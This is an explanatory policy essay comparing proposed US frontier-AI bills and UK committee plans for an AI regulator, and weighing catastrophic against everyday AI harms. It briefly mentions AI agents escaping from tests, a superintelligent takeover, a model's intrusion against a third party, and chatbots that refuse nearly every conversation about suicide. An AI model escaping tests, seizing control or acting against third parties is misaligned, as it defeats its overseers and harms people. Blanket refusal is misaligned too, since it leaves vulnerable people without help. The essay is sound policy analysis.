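American companies have so far accepted voluntary checks. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Three proposals in Congress would go further.

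The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. As introduced in July, it would have a new Commerce Department official license outside organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that developers of frontier models would also have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. The SAFE AI Act has similar duties. The outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to a comparison Transformer published in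 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat); Trahan revised it in November | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Main check | Licensed outside assessors | Government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies |
| When the government could stop a model | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | When it refuses approval | "Serious and immediate danger" |
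| Stronger state laws | Barred in July, kept in the November revision | Kept | Kept |

All three mainly address catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both kinds of harm, because a danger can be serious and immediate without threatening thousands of people. Transformer reports that the act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it may not describe a chatbot-linked death, because the person who dies is usually the product's user rather than a third party. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

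The last row of the table probably matters most for everyday harm. A federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place lets California keep its chatbot rules and lets other states copy them. Congress could then concentrate on frontier developers, which are hard for a single state to regulate, without taking protections away from people harmed by chatbots. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted anything he thinks might slow the industry, and he would have to sign the bill.

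### Agreement without shared reasons

AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term ones can support the same policies without settling their dispute. They borrowed legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on who should win a case but disagree about the principle behind the ruling, and the court can still function.

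Two British committees reached this kind of agreement in the autumn of 2026. The business committee started from rogue agents and cyberattacks, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights from discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the human rights committee, like the business committee, wants a statutory AI body with power to impose sanctions. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, that body would test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. The human rights committee's chair, the MP Alex Sobel, has also addressed catastrophic risk by proposing a "kill switch" for AI and a ban on superintelligence.

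Such agreements help more with passing a law than with running the body it creates. If Parliament set up the regulator with 200 staff, somebody would have to decide how many study hiring software and how many study agents that escape from tests, and the two committees would probably disagree. Ludlam and colleagues also warn that a single body for every sector might lack specialist knowledge of any of them. Parliament could reduce the risk by writing both duties into the regulator's remit and making it publish how it divides its staff.

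Another argument for common ground is that the two kinds of harm are not separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken institutions and reinforce one another, until society collapses from a shock it would once have survived. If that is right, a rule against deepfakes in elections also reduces catastrophic risk.

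Kasirzadeh's argument depends on whether such harms build on one another, which nobody has measured for AI. Societies have also absorbed a great deal of fraud and false information without collapsing. Slow damage gives governments time to notice and change course, which an engineered pandemic might not. The argument is a good reason to track how harms interact, but a weaker one for treating every everyday harm as a step towards disaster, because a government that did so would have no way to set priorities.

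Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer more practical common ground in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), where they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from a harm, whatever its source. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from any attacker, and a well-staffed crisis line helps a suicidal teenager whichever chatbot they were using. Resilience also protects against harm from downloaded models. But it moves much of the cost from AI companies to taxpayers, and recovery from the very worst outcomes is impossible.

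### Where the aims conflict

The two goals conflict most over public reporting. Parents, doctors and rival companies all benefit from a detailed account of how a chatbot failed a user, provided the family's privacy is protected. An equally detailed account of how a model helped someone alter a virus could help the next person do it. American officials have already cited security as a reason to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. Software security researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish the details after it is fixed. A regulator could similarly announce an incident promptly, including its severity and the model involved, and withhold only the method. This works less well for biology, because human vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed as quickly as a software flaw.

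The two aims also call for different evidence. Requiring developers to prove a model safe in laboratory tests before release would suit officials who fear an attack, but no developer could meet that requirement for dependence, which appears only once people use the model. If regulators waited for evidence from use, they would act too late to stop a bioweapon. Most general-purpose models need testing both before release and some months afterwards.

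A developer that tightened all refusals equally might reduce catastrophic risk but increase everyday harm. If a model refuses nearly every question about making viruses more infectious, a few scientists lose time, but if it refuses nearly every conversation about suicide, it turns away people who may have nobody else to talk to.

Restricting who can use a model can reduce catastrophic risk while making everyday harm harder to detect. Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". That makes sense for a model that finds thousands of software flaws. But it also leaves fewer independent researchers able to check the model for bias, and gives more power to the companies and governments that decide who counts as a good actor.

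### Risks that nobody owns

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that organisations overlook because they are hard to measure and fall outside everyone's job. AI poses several such risks. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, a British government guide, contrasts deepfakes, which attract media attention because they are visible and easy to anticipate, with the risk that an employee forgets to check a report written with AI. It compares such errors to a plane crash in which a junior pilot kept hinting that fuel was low but never said "emergency", and the captain didn't understand until too late.

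One official's failure to check an AI-written report is too small a problem for people who work on catastrophic risk, and it rarely concerns people who work on everyday harm because it has no obvious victim. But if thousands of officials make the same kind of mistake with the same model, the errors could affect benefit payments or medical guidance for years. The loss of skills when software does people's work, and of jobs that disappear a few at a time, can be overlooked and add up in the same way.

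Most of the nine measures would miss these risks because there is no incident to report, nobody intends any harm, and a person who received bad advice from a tired civil servant is unlikely to sue an AI developer. Whistleblower protection might help if staff noticed the problem. A cheaper remedy is to check for errors deliberately. For example, auditors could review a random sample of AI-assisted decisions in each department every year and compare the error rate with that of decisions people made alone. Ministers would then have to name someone responsible for acting on the result.
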